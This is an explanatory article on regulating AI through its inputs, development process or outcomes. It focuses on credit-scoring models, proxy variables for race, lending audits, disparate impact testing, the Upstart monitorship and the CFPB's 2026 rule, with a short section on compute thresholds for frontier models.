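# Regulating AI through its inputs, its development process or its outcomes, and what each approach misses

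## Three places where a rule can act on an AI system

AI regulation is the set of laws and agency rules that bind organisations when they build or use AI systems. Some of these laws name AI, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does. Others are decades older, such as the 1974 US ban on discrimination in lending, which applies whether a lender relies on a computer score or a loan officer. The laws also apply at different stages of an AI system's life, and much of what a law can catch depends on the stage.

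An *input rule* governs what may go into an AI system, or is triggered by what goes in, such as a variable, a source of data or an amount of computing power. A *process rule* governs how an organisation builds, tests, documents and oversees a system, whatever the results. An *outcome rule* attaches consequences to what the system does in use, through tests of its results or liability for harm.

Food law contains all three and is easier to picture than software. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye, in food and swallowed medicines. Food makers have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes (FDA, 2025). The agency acted under a 1960 clause that forbids it to authorise a colouring that causes cancer in people or animals. Red No. 3 caused cancer in male rats at high doses, through a hormonal mechanism that humans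 do not share, and the agency says the evidence does not support claims that the dye endangers people. The ban applies regardless, and an inspector can enforce it without finding anybody who fell ill.

A requirement to write a hygiene plan is a process rule. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require such plans from meat and poultry plants, under a system known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how a plant charts each stage of production, lists what could contaminate the meat there, picks the points at which it can remove the danger, sets a limit for each point and records whether it stayed within the limits. The government requires the plan but lets the plant choose the limits.

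A food-poisoning lawsuit belongs with outcome rules, because a customer has no claim without an illness, however dirty the kitchen. *Juries Award Higher Amounts for Severe Foodborne Illnesses* (Buzby and Frenzen, 2004) covers 175 such lawsuits that US courts resolved between 1988 and 1997. The customers won 55 of them, with a median award of $25,560.

Writers on regulation use other names for much the same division. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses "management-based", "process-oriented" and "risk-based" for rules that make a firm assess and manage its own risks, and "performance-based" for rules that set a required result and let the firm choose the method.

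### A loan model, from the first data to a default

In this fictional example, a lender makes three-year loans of $5,000 and has records of 40,000 past loans. Each record lists what the lender knew on the day of the application, such as income, existing debts, months in the current job and missed payments. It also shows whether the borrower repaid or defaulted (stopped paying).

A predictive model is a formula that uses what the lender knew to forecast what will happen. To train it, a computer starts with arbitrary weights on income, debts and other factors. It then repeatedly forecasts the results of past loans, compares the forecasts with the records, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weight on missed payments grows without anyone programming it to, because past borrowers who had missed payments defaulted more often. The model therefore reproduces whatever patterns the old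 records contain, including those created by the lender's own earlier choices about whom to lend to.

Input rules apply first, while the lender is still assembling the records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the detailed US rules on credit discrimination. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars a lender from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, so the lender leaves those columns out. Some input rules are more detailed than a ban. A statistically sound scoring system may use an applicant's age, as long as age does not count against people of 62 or over, while a loan officer who decides by judgement may not base the decision on age directly. The same section forbids a lender to consider whether an applicant has a telephone listing but lets it consider whether there is a telephone in the home.

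The lender trains its model on 30,000 of the records and keeps back 10,000 to test it. About nine in a hundred of the test borrowers whom the model gave a 9 per cent chance of default did default, so the forecasts look sound. Most of a process rule's requirements apply at this stage. The lender would have to write down how the model could do harm, test for those harms, keep the results, and name somebody with the power to overrule the score. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, compared UK rules on online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU's AI Act, and found the same four steps in all of them: identify the risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then repair and improve. Under such a rule, the lender can still choose how much weight to give income.

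Next the lender picks a cut-off. It earns $600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that goes bad, so with a default chance of *p* it breaks even where

600 × (1 − *p*) = 4,000 × *p*,

which gives a *p* of about 13 per cent. It lends to anyone below that line. An applicant, call her Ana, types in her details, and the model returns 9 per cent. The lender can expect to make 0.91 × $600 − 0.09 × $4,000, or $186, on a loan to someone like her, and it approves. An input rule applies here for a second time, because Ana's own details are inputs too. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) in fact proposes that regulation should concentrate on the data that go into a system while it operates, rather than work backwards from all the harm its outputs might do.

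Ten months later Ana loses her job and stops paying. Her default alone does not show that the model failed, since a 9 per cent forecast implies about nine defaults among every hundred borrowers like her. An outcome rule usually needs more evidence. A regulator might compare many decisions and find that the lender approved 64 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group and 48 per cent from another. Or Ana might sue, arguing that the system left out half the debts she declared and that the lender should never have made the loan.

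The comparison between groups corresponds to the legal idea of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. A protected group shares a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The US credit regulation recognised disparate impact claims from 1977 until the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed them. Two organisations have since challenged that rule in court, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

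Results also depend on things the lender does not control. Using a lender as their example, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) note in *Regulating Algorithms* that the number of defaults depends partly on who applies and on the state of the economy. If the largest factory in Ana's town closes, defaults will rise even though no weight in the model has changed.

### What a rule governs, and when somebody checks it

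The stage of an AI system's life that a rule governs and the moment when an authority checks compliance can be years apart. Gillis and colleagues, who model regulation as a game between a regulator and a lender, call the first "rule timing" and the second "scrutiny timing".

A ban on lenders using race governs their choice of data, before any training. An authority could check compliance at that point by refusing a licence to any lender that has not shown which variables it will use. It could instead require the lender to file an assessment before launch showing that the finished model complies. Or it could investigate what went into the model only after applicants from a minority group complain of unfair treatment. The ban is the same in all three cases, but in the third the model has already been used to assess people before the authority checks it.

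Even after launch, an authority can check compliance without waiting for a complaint. The FDIC, which supervises many US banks, includes the credit regulation in its compliance examiners' manual. Hygiene plans fall in between. A meat plant does not need the government's approval before it adopts its plan, but Coglianese and Lazer explain that inspectors can later find the plant in breach if the plan falls short or the plant ships contaminated food.

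Regulators can check compliance with a rule at the stage it governs or later, but not earlier. Gillis and colleagues divide a system's life into three stages: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Pairing a stage for the rule with a stage for the check gives nine combinations, of which six are possible. Nobody can check how well a model fits its training data before the data exist, or measure the gap in real approvals before real people have applied. Within those limits, regulators mainly have to weigh the work of checking against the delay. An authority that waits for signs of trouble has fewer models to examine, but harm can continue until it examines them.

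These stages do not correspond exactly to inputs, processes and outcomes. A process rule can apply to the lender at every stage, requiring a risk assessment before it gathers data, tests on the finished model and monitoring after launch. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets quality standards for training data, which are an input, but Gillis and colleagues place the article in their middle stage, with the rules that apply once the training data are available.

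### Laws that mix the three

Few laws use only one kind of rule. The hygiene regulation is mostly a process rule, but a plant that ships spoiled meat breaks it whatever process it followed, so that part is an outcome rule. Some laws also use an input only to determine who must obey the rest of the law, without banning or limiting the input itself.

The clearest examples concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A frontier model learns in the same basic way as the loan model, by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on existing data. But its data are an enormous collection of text and other material, its weights number in the billions or more, and much of its training consists of predicting the next piece of text. The trained model can write, translate, program and do many other things that nobody specified in advance,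 whereas the loan model answers one question. Developers measure the amount of computation as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations they use to train the model.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses that number as a legal threshold. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one that was trained on broad data, can be adapted to a wide range of tasks and took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need just over three years to do that many. Developers may train models above the threshold, but they must then publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes a death, within 15 days of discovering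 it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a document setting out how they manage catastrophic risk. The law therefore uses an input to determine which models it covers, mainly imposes duties on the development process, and requires incident reports based on what a model has done.

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

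Chemical safety law used the same device much earlier. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the US Congress ordered a set of management practices for firms that hold more than a specified amount of certain dangerous chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer treat the resulting regulation as a close relative of the hygiene plan. The quantity of chemical on site only determines which firms must analyse what could go wrong. Race works differently in the loan example, because a lender breaks the law by using it at all.

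### Blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of failure that can happen while everybody fully obeys a rule, or that the rule gives nobody the means to detect. Better enforcement would help if the lender slipped race into its data, because that breaks the input rule, but it does nothing about a blind spot. Anyone assessing a law on AI should therefore ask what could go wrong while everybody fully obeys it.

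Suppose the lender fully complies with the input rule by excluding every forbidden variable, but its 40,000 records all come from years when jobs were plentiful. When a recession arrives, the model's default forecasts turn out far too low, and the lender makes thousands of loans to people who cannot repay them.

Or suppose that the lender buys its job history data from an outside company whose files are out of date for seasonal workers. The lender lists its risks, runs its tests and files its reports. The tests miss the problem because the records held back for testing contain the same errors, and the supplier has not mentioned them. Reed and colleagues say that firms in AI supply chains generally tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. They also discuss AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal that a user sets.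 An agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions, so that it no longer behaves quite as it did when its makers tested it.

Outcome rules depend on somebody noticing the outcome. A seasonal worker whom the model wrongly refuses a loan may never learn that an old file was the reason. Without a loan she can neither repay nor default, so the lender's repayment figures will never show the mistake. A comparison of approval rates between ethnic groups will not show it either if the error affects the groups equally. For a sense of scale, Buzby and Frenzen (1999) estimated in *Food Safety and Product Liability* that fewer than one in ten thousand US cases of food poisoning led to a lawsuit.

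## Removing race from a credit model

The lender in the loan example deleted race from its records because US law forbids it to consider race. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of lenders' practices by the non-profit group Upturn, identifies four laws as the foundation of US fair lending regulation and describes the current administration as working to dismantle the system. Two of the four contain the ban. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans and forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers credit of every kind and originally banned discrimination by sex and marital status. Congress added race, colour, religion and other grounds in 1976, and the list now includes age and income from public assistance. Of the other two laws, one makes lenders disclose data on mortgage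 applications and the other encourages banks to serve low-income households in the areas where they operate.

A lender that breaks the ban commits disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. It can do this without disliking anyone. It might, for example, charge women more because its records correctly show that women in its area lose their jobs more often than men. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Talia Gillis, a Columbia law professor who also co-wrote the study of rule timing described earlier, concludes in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that the law probably forbids it however accurate the records are. Redlining, in which a lender refuses loans to people from mostly minority neighbourhoods, usually counts as disparate treatment too, even though the lender looks only at an address.

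In principle, the ban is easier to enforce on algorithms than on people. A loan officer who meets an applicant sees her sex and guesses her age, and it is hard to prove afterwards whether either affected the decision. A programmer can delete race from a model's inputs, and an inspector can confirm the deletion by reading the list of inputs. Two applicants who differ only in race must then get the same forecast. Goldman Sachs relied on this reasoning in 2019, after a man complained that his Apple Card, which the bank issued, had a credit limit twenty times his wife's. The bank answered that its algorithms "do not know your gender".

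The credit regulation's allowance for age in scoring systems is a partial exception, but Gillis doubts that a lender using machine learning could use it. A traditional scorecard gives a fixed number of points for each answer, which anyone can read. In a model whose variables interact, no single number shows what age contributed, so the lender could not prove that it treats older applicants at least as well as younger ones, and deleting age as well is safer.

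### What the other columns give away

Deleting a trait such as race works only if it cannot be inferred from the remaining data. Gillis imagines a lender that deletes age and predicts default from people's Amazon purchases. Older borrowers are less likely to live long enough to repay, and they shop differently from younger ones. A model that closely fits past defaults to purchases will therefore predict a higher risk of default for older shoppers, even though the lender has no record of anyone's age.

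To see how far this goes with ordinary lending data, she built a fictional lender out of real mortgage applications. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had gathered the applications for 1990 and added a survey of the applicants' finances, jobs and properties, which makes the data unusually detailed. The data show which applications lenders approved but not which borrowers later defaulted, so she simulated the defaults. She fitted a formula to the approval decisions, leaving out race and ethnicity, and scaled it until the default rate among approved borrowers matched a published one. This gave each applicant a probability of default. She then drew at random, using these probabilities, to decide who defaulted. She had developed the method with Jann Spiess in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019).

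The fictional lender trains its model on 2,000 of these borrowers, with more than 40 variables each, and tests it on another 2,000. The model is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants through a series of questions. In her example tree, an applicant who obtained mortgage insurance and whose debts take more than 75 per cent of income gets a forecast of 80 per cent.

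She also deleted one characteristic at a time and trained a model to guess it from the remaining variables. She measured the guesses by AUC (area under the curve). For age, this is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen applicant older than the Boston area's median age than to a randomly chosen younger one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Her models scored 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status.

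These are the most reliable results in the article because they don't depend on the simulated defaults. Age, marital status and the variables that predict them all come from the original records. She considers both figures lower limits because the Boston data contain mostly traditional lending variables. A lender with shopping or phone records could probably predict age and marital status more accurately.

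A default model will not necessarily use a characteristic just because it could recover it. Race may predict default only because it stands in for something the lender cannot see, such as family wealth. If the lender obtains good data on wealth, race adds little, so better data reduce the problem. But age and marital status can affect repayment directly, and richer data let the model reconstruct them more accurately. Gillis concludes that a model that excludes such characteristics may eventually behave just like one that includes them.

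A natural fix is to remove proxies as well, which are permitted variables, or combinations of them, that carry information about a protected characteristic. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed letting lenders answer some discrimination claims by showing that their models did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected characteristics. It dropped the provision from the final rule a year later.

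It is hard to decide which variables count as proxies for race. A rule against anything that correlates strongly with race would remove much of what lenders have always used, including income and credit history. A narrower rule, against variables that are useful only as stand-ins for race, would remove hardly any. Even a postcode, the textbook example, gives a lender information about local house prices, which affect default.

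Gillis tested the correlation rule on her fictional lender by removing race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it, then retraining the model. The gap between the median forecasts for white and non-white borrowers shrank but did not close. Part of the shrinkage occurred because a model with fewer variables has less information and gives everybody more similar forecasts. The rest of the gap remained because the rule screens variables one by one. Renting, a short credit file and a large household may each be a weak clue to an applicant's race but together be a strong one.

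She also reports that the ordinary mortgage variables predicted whether a borrower was Black better than postcode areas did, but the AUC figures printed beside this claim are in the opposite order, perhaps by mistake.

### When deleting race widens the gap

Removing race from a credit model may fail to hide it, and hiding it can also make forecasts for a minority group less accurate. Gillis shows this with an invented case in which ability is spread equally across racial groups and more able people default less. The lender cannot observe ability and sees only whether borrowers went to college. Colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so many able minority borrowers never attended. College attendance is therefore a less reliable sign of ability for minority borrowers than for white borrowers.

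She presents the result as a graph, but a made-up example shows how it arises. Suppose there are 800 white and 200 minority applicants. In each group, half have high ability and a 4 per cent chance of default, and half have low ability and a 20 per cent chance. All the high-ability white applicants went to college, but only half of the high-ability minority applicants did. None of the low-ability applicants went.

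| | White applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Went to college | 400, of whom 4% default | 50, of whom 4% default |
| Did not go | 400, of whom 20% default | 150, of whom 14.7% default |
| True average risk | 12% | 12% |
| Average forecast without race | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Average forecast with race | 12% | 12% |

Without race, the model must give everyone who did not go to college the same forecast, 18.5 per cent. This mostly reflects the white applicants because there are more of them. It is a little too low for them and much too high for the minority applicants, three-quarters of whom did not go to college. This creates a gap of 3.6 points between the forecasts for two groups whose true risk is identical. With race, the model can give minority applicants who did not go to college their own forecast of 14.7 per cent, and the gap disappears.

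A lender that added race to its model would very likely be breaking the law by giving two people with the same record different forecasts because of their race. Adding race also does not always narrow the gap. Including a protected characteristic that is itself related to default will usually widen it, and Gillis argues that nobody can tell in advance whether the gap will widen or narrow.

Evidence supports the central assumption that a lender's information can be less reliable for some groups. Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), measured how well a widely used US credit score, taken when people applied for a mortgage, predicted whether they later defaulted. For rejected applicants, they used defaults on other debts, such as car loans. The score was 7 to 9 per cent less predictive, measured by AUC, for minority or low-income applicants.

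### An audit of 79,251 loans

Lenders seldom let outsiders see enough data to test their models. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses data shared by a large US online platform, including every variable the platform used to estimate risk. The platform approves and prices personal loans with no human involvement, and its model excludes race and gender. The main data cover 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with the monthly repayments on each. The law stops lenders from recording race or gender for loans of this type, so the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

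The study compared the returns on loans to different groups. If a lender judges risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same return, because higher interest makes up for higher losses. If one group's loans earn more than the others', that group is paying too much for its risk. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent a year, while loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent. Loans to women earned 9.1 per cent and loans to men 8.3 per cent. The platform was therefore charging Black borrowers too little for their risk and charging women too much compared with men.

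Coots and colleagues tested two innocent explanations for the lower returns on loans to Black and male borrowers and found support for neither. The platform deliberately seeks higher returns on riskier loans, so the gaps could have arisen if these borrowers were safer. They were among the riskiest groups, however, and the platform had set them some of the highest target returns. The gaps could also have arisen if these borrowers shopped around more and took only the good offers, but the same gaps appeared when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

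A model is well calibrated if its forecasts match what happens, as in the loan example, where about nine in a hundred test borrowers with a 9 per cent forecast defaulted. A model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for every group of borrowers. Suppose 80 of the hundred come from a group with a true risk of 8 per cent, and 20 come from a group with a true risk of 13 per cent. The average risk is 9 per cent, but a lender charging all of them for a 9 per cent risk overcharges the larger group and undercharges the smaller one.

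The platform would not share its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables, again without race or gender. It underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. To check whether the platform's model made the same errors, they compared default rates among borrowers whom the platform had charged the same interest rate. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. This evidence is indirect, but the pattern is hard to explain if the platform's forecasts were right.

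Adding estimated race and gender to the model corrected the forecasts for every group. Overall accuracy barely changed, with the AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667, so an inspector who checked only that measure would have noticed almost nothing. But the change would lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants, raise them by 1.5 points for women, and raise average interest rates for Black borrowers by 0.8 points, and it would also be illegal.

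In the college example, a model without race overstates the risk of minority applicants, but in the audit, such a model understates the risk of Black borrowers and overstates that of women. The list of permitted variables would look equally harmless in both cases. Whether the ban on using race failed in the audit depends on its purpose. The platform did as it should if the aim is for lenders to ignore race, but not if the aim is equal prices for equal risk.

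Coots and colleagues do not know what caused the error. They suggest that groups may differ in something the lender cannot see, such as relatives who can help with a payment after a job loss. The audit covers one lender and tests only prices, so a lender that turned away minority applicants at random but priced the remaining loans fairly would pass.

### Stricter limits on inputs

Unlike Gillis, some scholars would restrict inputs further. Robert Bartlett, a co-author of the audit, earlier proposed an "input accountability test" with Adair Morse, Nancy Wallace and Richard Stanton. As Gillis describes it, the test splits each variable into a part that predicts what the lender legitimately cares about, such as repayment, and a remainder. If the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic, the lender must drop the variable.

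Suppose, for example, that borrowers who repaid had held their current jobs for 48 months on average, but the average was 50 months for the white borrowers in this group and 40 for the minority borrowers. All of them repaid, so repayment cannot explain the ten-month difference, and months in the current job fails as a variable. A ban on race alone would still have allowed it.

Gillis objects that even traditional variables would probably fail the test, and that lenders might have to stop fitting loan terms to individuals altogether. A short calculation supports her. Suppose a perfect variable equals each applicant's true chance of default, which is either 5 or 20 per cent. In one group 80 per cent of applicants have the lower risk, and in another group 50 per cent do. Among those who go on to repay, the average risk is 7.6 per cent in the first group and 11.9 per cent in the second, because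 many risky borrowers still repay. The remainder differs between the groups, so the perfect variable fails, at least if the lender measures creditworthiness by who repaid. The test can therefore reject a variable as unfair when it only reflects a difference in risk between the groups. Defenders of the test would need a better measure of creditworthiness than repayment, and lenders rarely have one.

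Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, writing about insurance, would let companies use only variables approved in advance, rather than any variable that isn't banned. A regulator would then not have to guess which of a thousand data points might be a proxy for race, and a lender could not add an applicant's phone model without approval just because it predicted default.

The result then depends on how the regulator chooses the list. Gillis points out that if the criterion is whether a variable predicts default, the algorithm is better at selecting variables than the regulator. A list of only traditional variables shuts out people without a traditional credit history. In 2010 about 11 per cent of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3 per cent had one too thin or too old to score. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely to be among them. Bartlett and his colleagues once suggested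 choosing variables from a theory of how households repay, based on income, debt, wealth and living costs. But lenders usually cannot observe wealth and must infer it from other variables, which brings back proxies for race.

Her objection is weaker if the list can grow. The mortgage company Fannie Mae began to count on-time rent payments in 2021, and a regulator could approve rent in the same way, though people waiting for credit would face a delay. A longer list still would not stop the model from combining approved variables. The 0.84 for age came from a dataset made up largely of the traditional variables that a cautious regulator would approve first. A short list would also make it harder to correct the problem the audit found in the platform's forecasts, because one legal way to do so would be to find additional variables that explain the missing risk.

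Economic theory offers a more direct argument for limiting inputs. A regulator usually cannot write a lender's formula, but it can decide what the lender sees, and a lender that cannot tell people apart has to treat them alike. In the loan example, the lender approves anyone with a default chance below 13 per cent. Half of the applicants have an 8 per cent chance and half have a 16 per cent chance, and only their neighbourhood distinguishes them. If the lender can see the neighbourhood, it approves only the safer half. If it can't, every applicant looks like a 12 per cent risk, and it approves them all, at an average profit of $48 a loan. If most minority applicants live in the riskier neighbourhoods, the limit widens their access to credit, and profit from the safer borrowers covers the expected losses on the riskier ones.

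Now suppose that 70 per cent of applicants have the 16 per cent chance. The average is 13.6 per cent, and the lender refuses everybody, including the safe applicants. Gillis warns of this danger when she writes that less accurate forecasts can shut vulnerable borrowers out of credit altogether. A regulator has to know the mix of applicants to tell whether it faces the first case, where the argument for limits is sound, or the second, where following it does harm. In Gillis's simulation, cutting the model down to a few traditional variables made it less accurate and drew the forecasts closer together.

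Privacy is a reason to limit inputs even where there is no gap between groups. US health insurers may not use genetic information, although it is clearly relevant to the cost of covering someone. One can defend such a rule by arguing that people should not have to reveal certain facts to buy insurance or borrow money. This argument still holds despite Gillis's objections, because a ban on collecting a fact spares people from being asked for it. But the ban may not keep the fact private. A lender that never asks whether an applicant is married may still hold data that predict it with an AUC of 0.90.

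The restriction on collecting race data also makes it harder to find out how a lender treats different races. The platform in the audit had no record of its borrowers' race, and Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that estimating race from names and addresses can considerably understate racial gaps.

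## Testing lending results for disparate impact, and the US retreat from it

A lender can delete race, screen out proxies and still refuse a much larger share of Black applicants than white ones. A disparate impact claim can challenge that result without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. The method, also called the effects test, comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or good scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the credit rules, extended the reasoning to lenders.

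### The three steps

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for the three-year loans in the earlier example, and the lender approves 600 of the white applicants and 420 of the Black applicants. The approval rates are 60 and 42 per cent, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.70.

Whoever brings the case must first show this gap and prove that the lender's practice caused it. No statute sets a minimum size for the gap, but Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithmic UDAP* that some commentators consider it large enough to matter when one group's loan approval rate is less than 0.90 times the other's. The gap must also be too large to blame on chance, as an 18-point gap between two groups of a thousand easily is.

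The lender then has to give a business justification. It would say that its model forecasts default and that each default costs it $4,000.

If that succeeds, the challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another model or policy that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. Such models often exist because many formulas fit the same loan records about equally well. A lender can look for them by dropping variables, changing the training settings, or training the model to reduce the gap as well as its errors. Suppose such a search finds the model on the right.

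| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 600 | 590 |
| Black applicants approved | 420 | 500 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| AUC | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| Default rate among approved | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| Expected profit | $283,560 | $277,950 |

The profit figures are again based on the lender earning $600 on a good loan and losing $4,000 on a bad one. Under the alternative, 80 more Black applicants and 10 fewer white applicants get loans, and the lender's profit falls by 2 per cent.

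Whether the lender would have to switch models depends on how much worse an alternative may perform. The test in the regulation's official commentary was whether the business need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. "As well" suggests that the alternative must match the current model, while "reasonably" suggests some slack. *Algorithmic UDAP* describes three rules that lenders use in practice. Some accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model on their chosen measure, some accept one within the current model's margin of error, and some accept one that still beats the model they used before. The alternative in the table passes the first rule but would fail one that allowed no loss.

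### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Mortgage lenders must record their applicants' race, but for most other loans the tester has to estimate it, as the platform in the loan audit did. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, makes an initial estimate from census data on how people with each surname describe their race, then adjusts that estimate by where the applicant lives.

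In a simplified example with only two groups, 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 40,000 of its white residents. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood fraction gives 0.00004 for Black and 0.000015 for white. The first number is 73 per cent of the total, so the method gives a 73 per cent chance that she is Black. The tester can label her Black or count her as 0.73 of a Black applicant.

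The errors can make the measured gap smaller or larger. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 white applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the tester labels them Black. If the lender approves them at the usual 60 per cent, the group labelled Black has 540 approvals out of 1,200, or 45 per cent, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Suppose instead that the tester labels 200 Black applicants white because they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If they are better off than average and the lender approves 60 per cent of them too, the 800 who remain have 300 approvals, or 37.5 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.63. A tester who doesn't know the applicants' actual race cannot tell which case applies, though the research cited in the loan audit suggests that the gap is understated.

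### Upstart and the price of accuracy

The most detailed public trial of the test on a working AI model involved Upstart, an online platform that approves and prices consumer loans using machine learning and unusual data, including applicants' education. In February 2020 an advocacy group reported that Upstart charged more to people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges than to similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this. That December it signed a contract with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

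The contract, as published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the monitor to look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", without specifying how close their predictiveness had to be to the original model's.

Relman Colfax's *Fourth and Final Report of the Independent Monitor* (2024) covers three years of monitoring Upstart's lending. The monitor found no strong evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, sex, national origin or age, although some variables predicted well whether a borrower was 62 or older. It warned that its method could miss proxies that the model built by combining variables. Differences in interest rates were too small to pursue, but Upstart approved Black applicants at a markedly lower rate than white applicants. Relman Colfax's *Second Report of the Independent Monitor* (2021) explains that the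 monitor measured this gap without adjusting for creditworthiness, so the gap did not prove a violation, but it did require the monitor to search for alternatives.

The search produced a model that the monitor, Relman Colfax, thought would probably have been workable and would have narrowed the gap. By then Upstart had updated its own model, so Relman Colfax recommended applying the same method to the new version instead of adopting that alternative. Upstart accepted nearly all the monitor's other advice but rejected its standard for judging an alternative, and the two sides never agreed on one.

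The monitor based its argument on the uncertainty in any measure of accuracy. If a lender tests a model on 10,000 loans, of which 900 defaulted, and gets an AUC of 0.700, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 0.68 and 0.72. The monitor thought a court would probably accept an alternative whose likely performance fell inside such a range. Upstart answered that this would reduce its models' accuracy too much. The monitor was not persuaded, but it conceded that a court might require the alternative's measured score to equal the original's. If so, it warned, "less discriminatory models may rarely if ever be adopted".

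That warning applies to a lender that has already tuned its model hard, since an alternative will nearly always score a little lower on the measure the lender was maximising. It applies less to a lender that never searched properly, because a wider search can find models that are both fairer and more accurate. The monitor's standard also has weaknesses. Both models are tested on the same 10,000 borrowers, so a lucky draw helps both, and a lender can measure the difference between them more precisely than either score. A lender that gave up 0.005 of AUC at each update, always within the margin of error, would also lose 0.05 after ten updates, though a limit on the total loss would prevent this.

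Upstart proposed its own alternative, which it said would greatly reduce the approval gap. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the monitor did not validate the claim. Upstart had joined the arrangement voluntarily, so nobody could order it to do more. The monitor, the company and the two groups jointly asked regulators to explain when a lender must adopt an alternative.

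### The 2026 rule

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that a year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Congress it no longer used the test in its supervision or enforcement of lending law. The Bureau published its final rule on 22 April 2026. Since the rule took effect on 21 July, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test.

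The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and the other listed traits. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under other statutes, it relied on phrases about the consequences of an action, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in employment law and "otherwise make unavailable" in housing law. The credit statute has no such phrase. The Bureau says the Federal Reserve Board relied only on committee reports in 1977 and never analysed the text. The CFPB also argues that fear of liability may lead lenders to consider race when they write their policies, or to avoid new methods whose effects on different groups they cannot predict.

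The rule drew about 64,500 comments, most of them hostile. Critics pointed out that *Griggs* used the words "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact, and that Congress wrote the credit statute three years later. A 1976 Senate report said courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". In 1995 and 1997 Congress rejected bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. On the practical argument, critics said the Bureau had given no example of a lender acting as it feared.

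The hardest objection for the Bureau to answer is that the Supreme Court said in 2015 that disparate impact applies to the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which also contains no phrase about consequences. The Bureau replies that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless unless disparate impact claims were possible. The reply is reasonable, but the Bureau concedes in a footnote to the rule that Congress added the exemption well after it passed the original section. If the section could support disparate impact claims before then, the credit statute might too. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does. By the Bureau's count, four federal appeals courts have touched on the question. Two accepted the claims with little analysis, and two assumed without deciding that they were possible.

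The rule still prohibits disparate treatment, and it covers proxies only if a lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour a group. A variable that a training program picked by itself because it stood in for race would seem to fall outside that wording unless the lender kept it on purpose.

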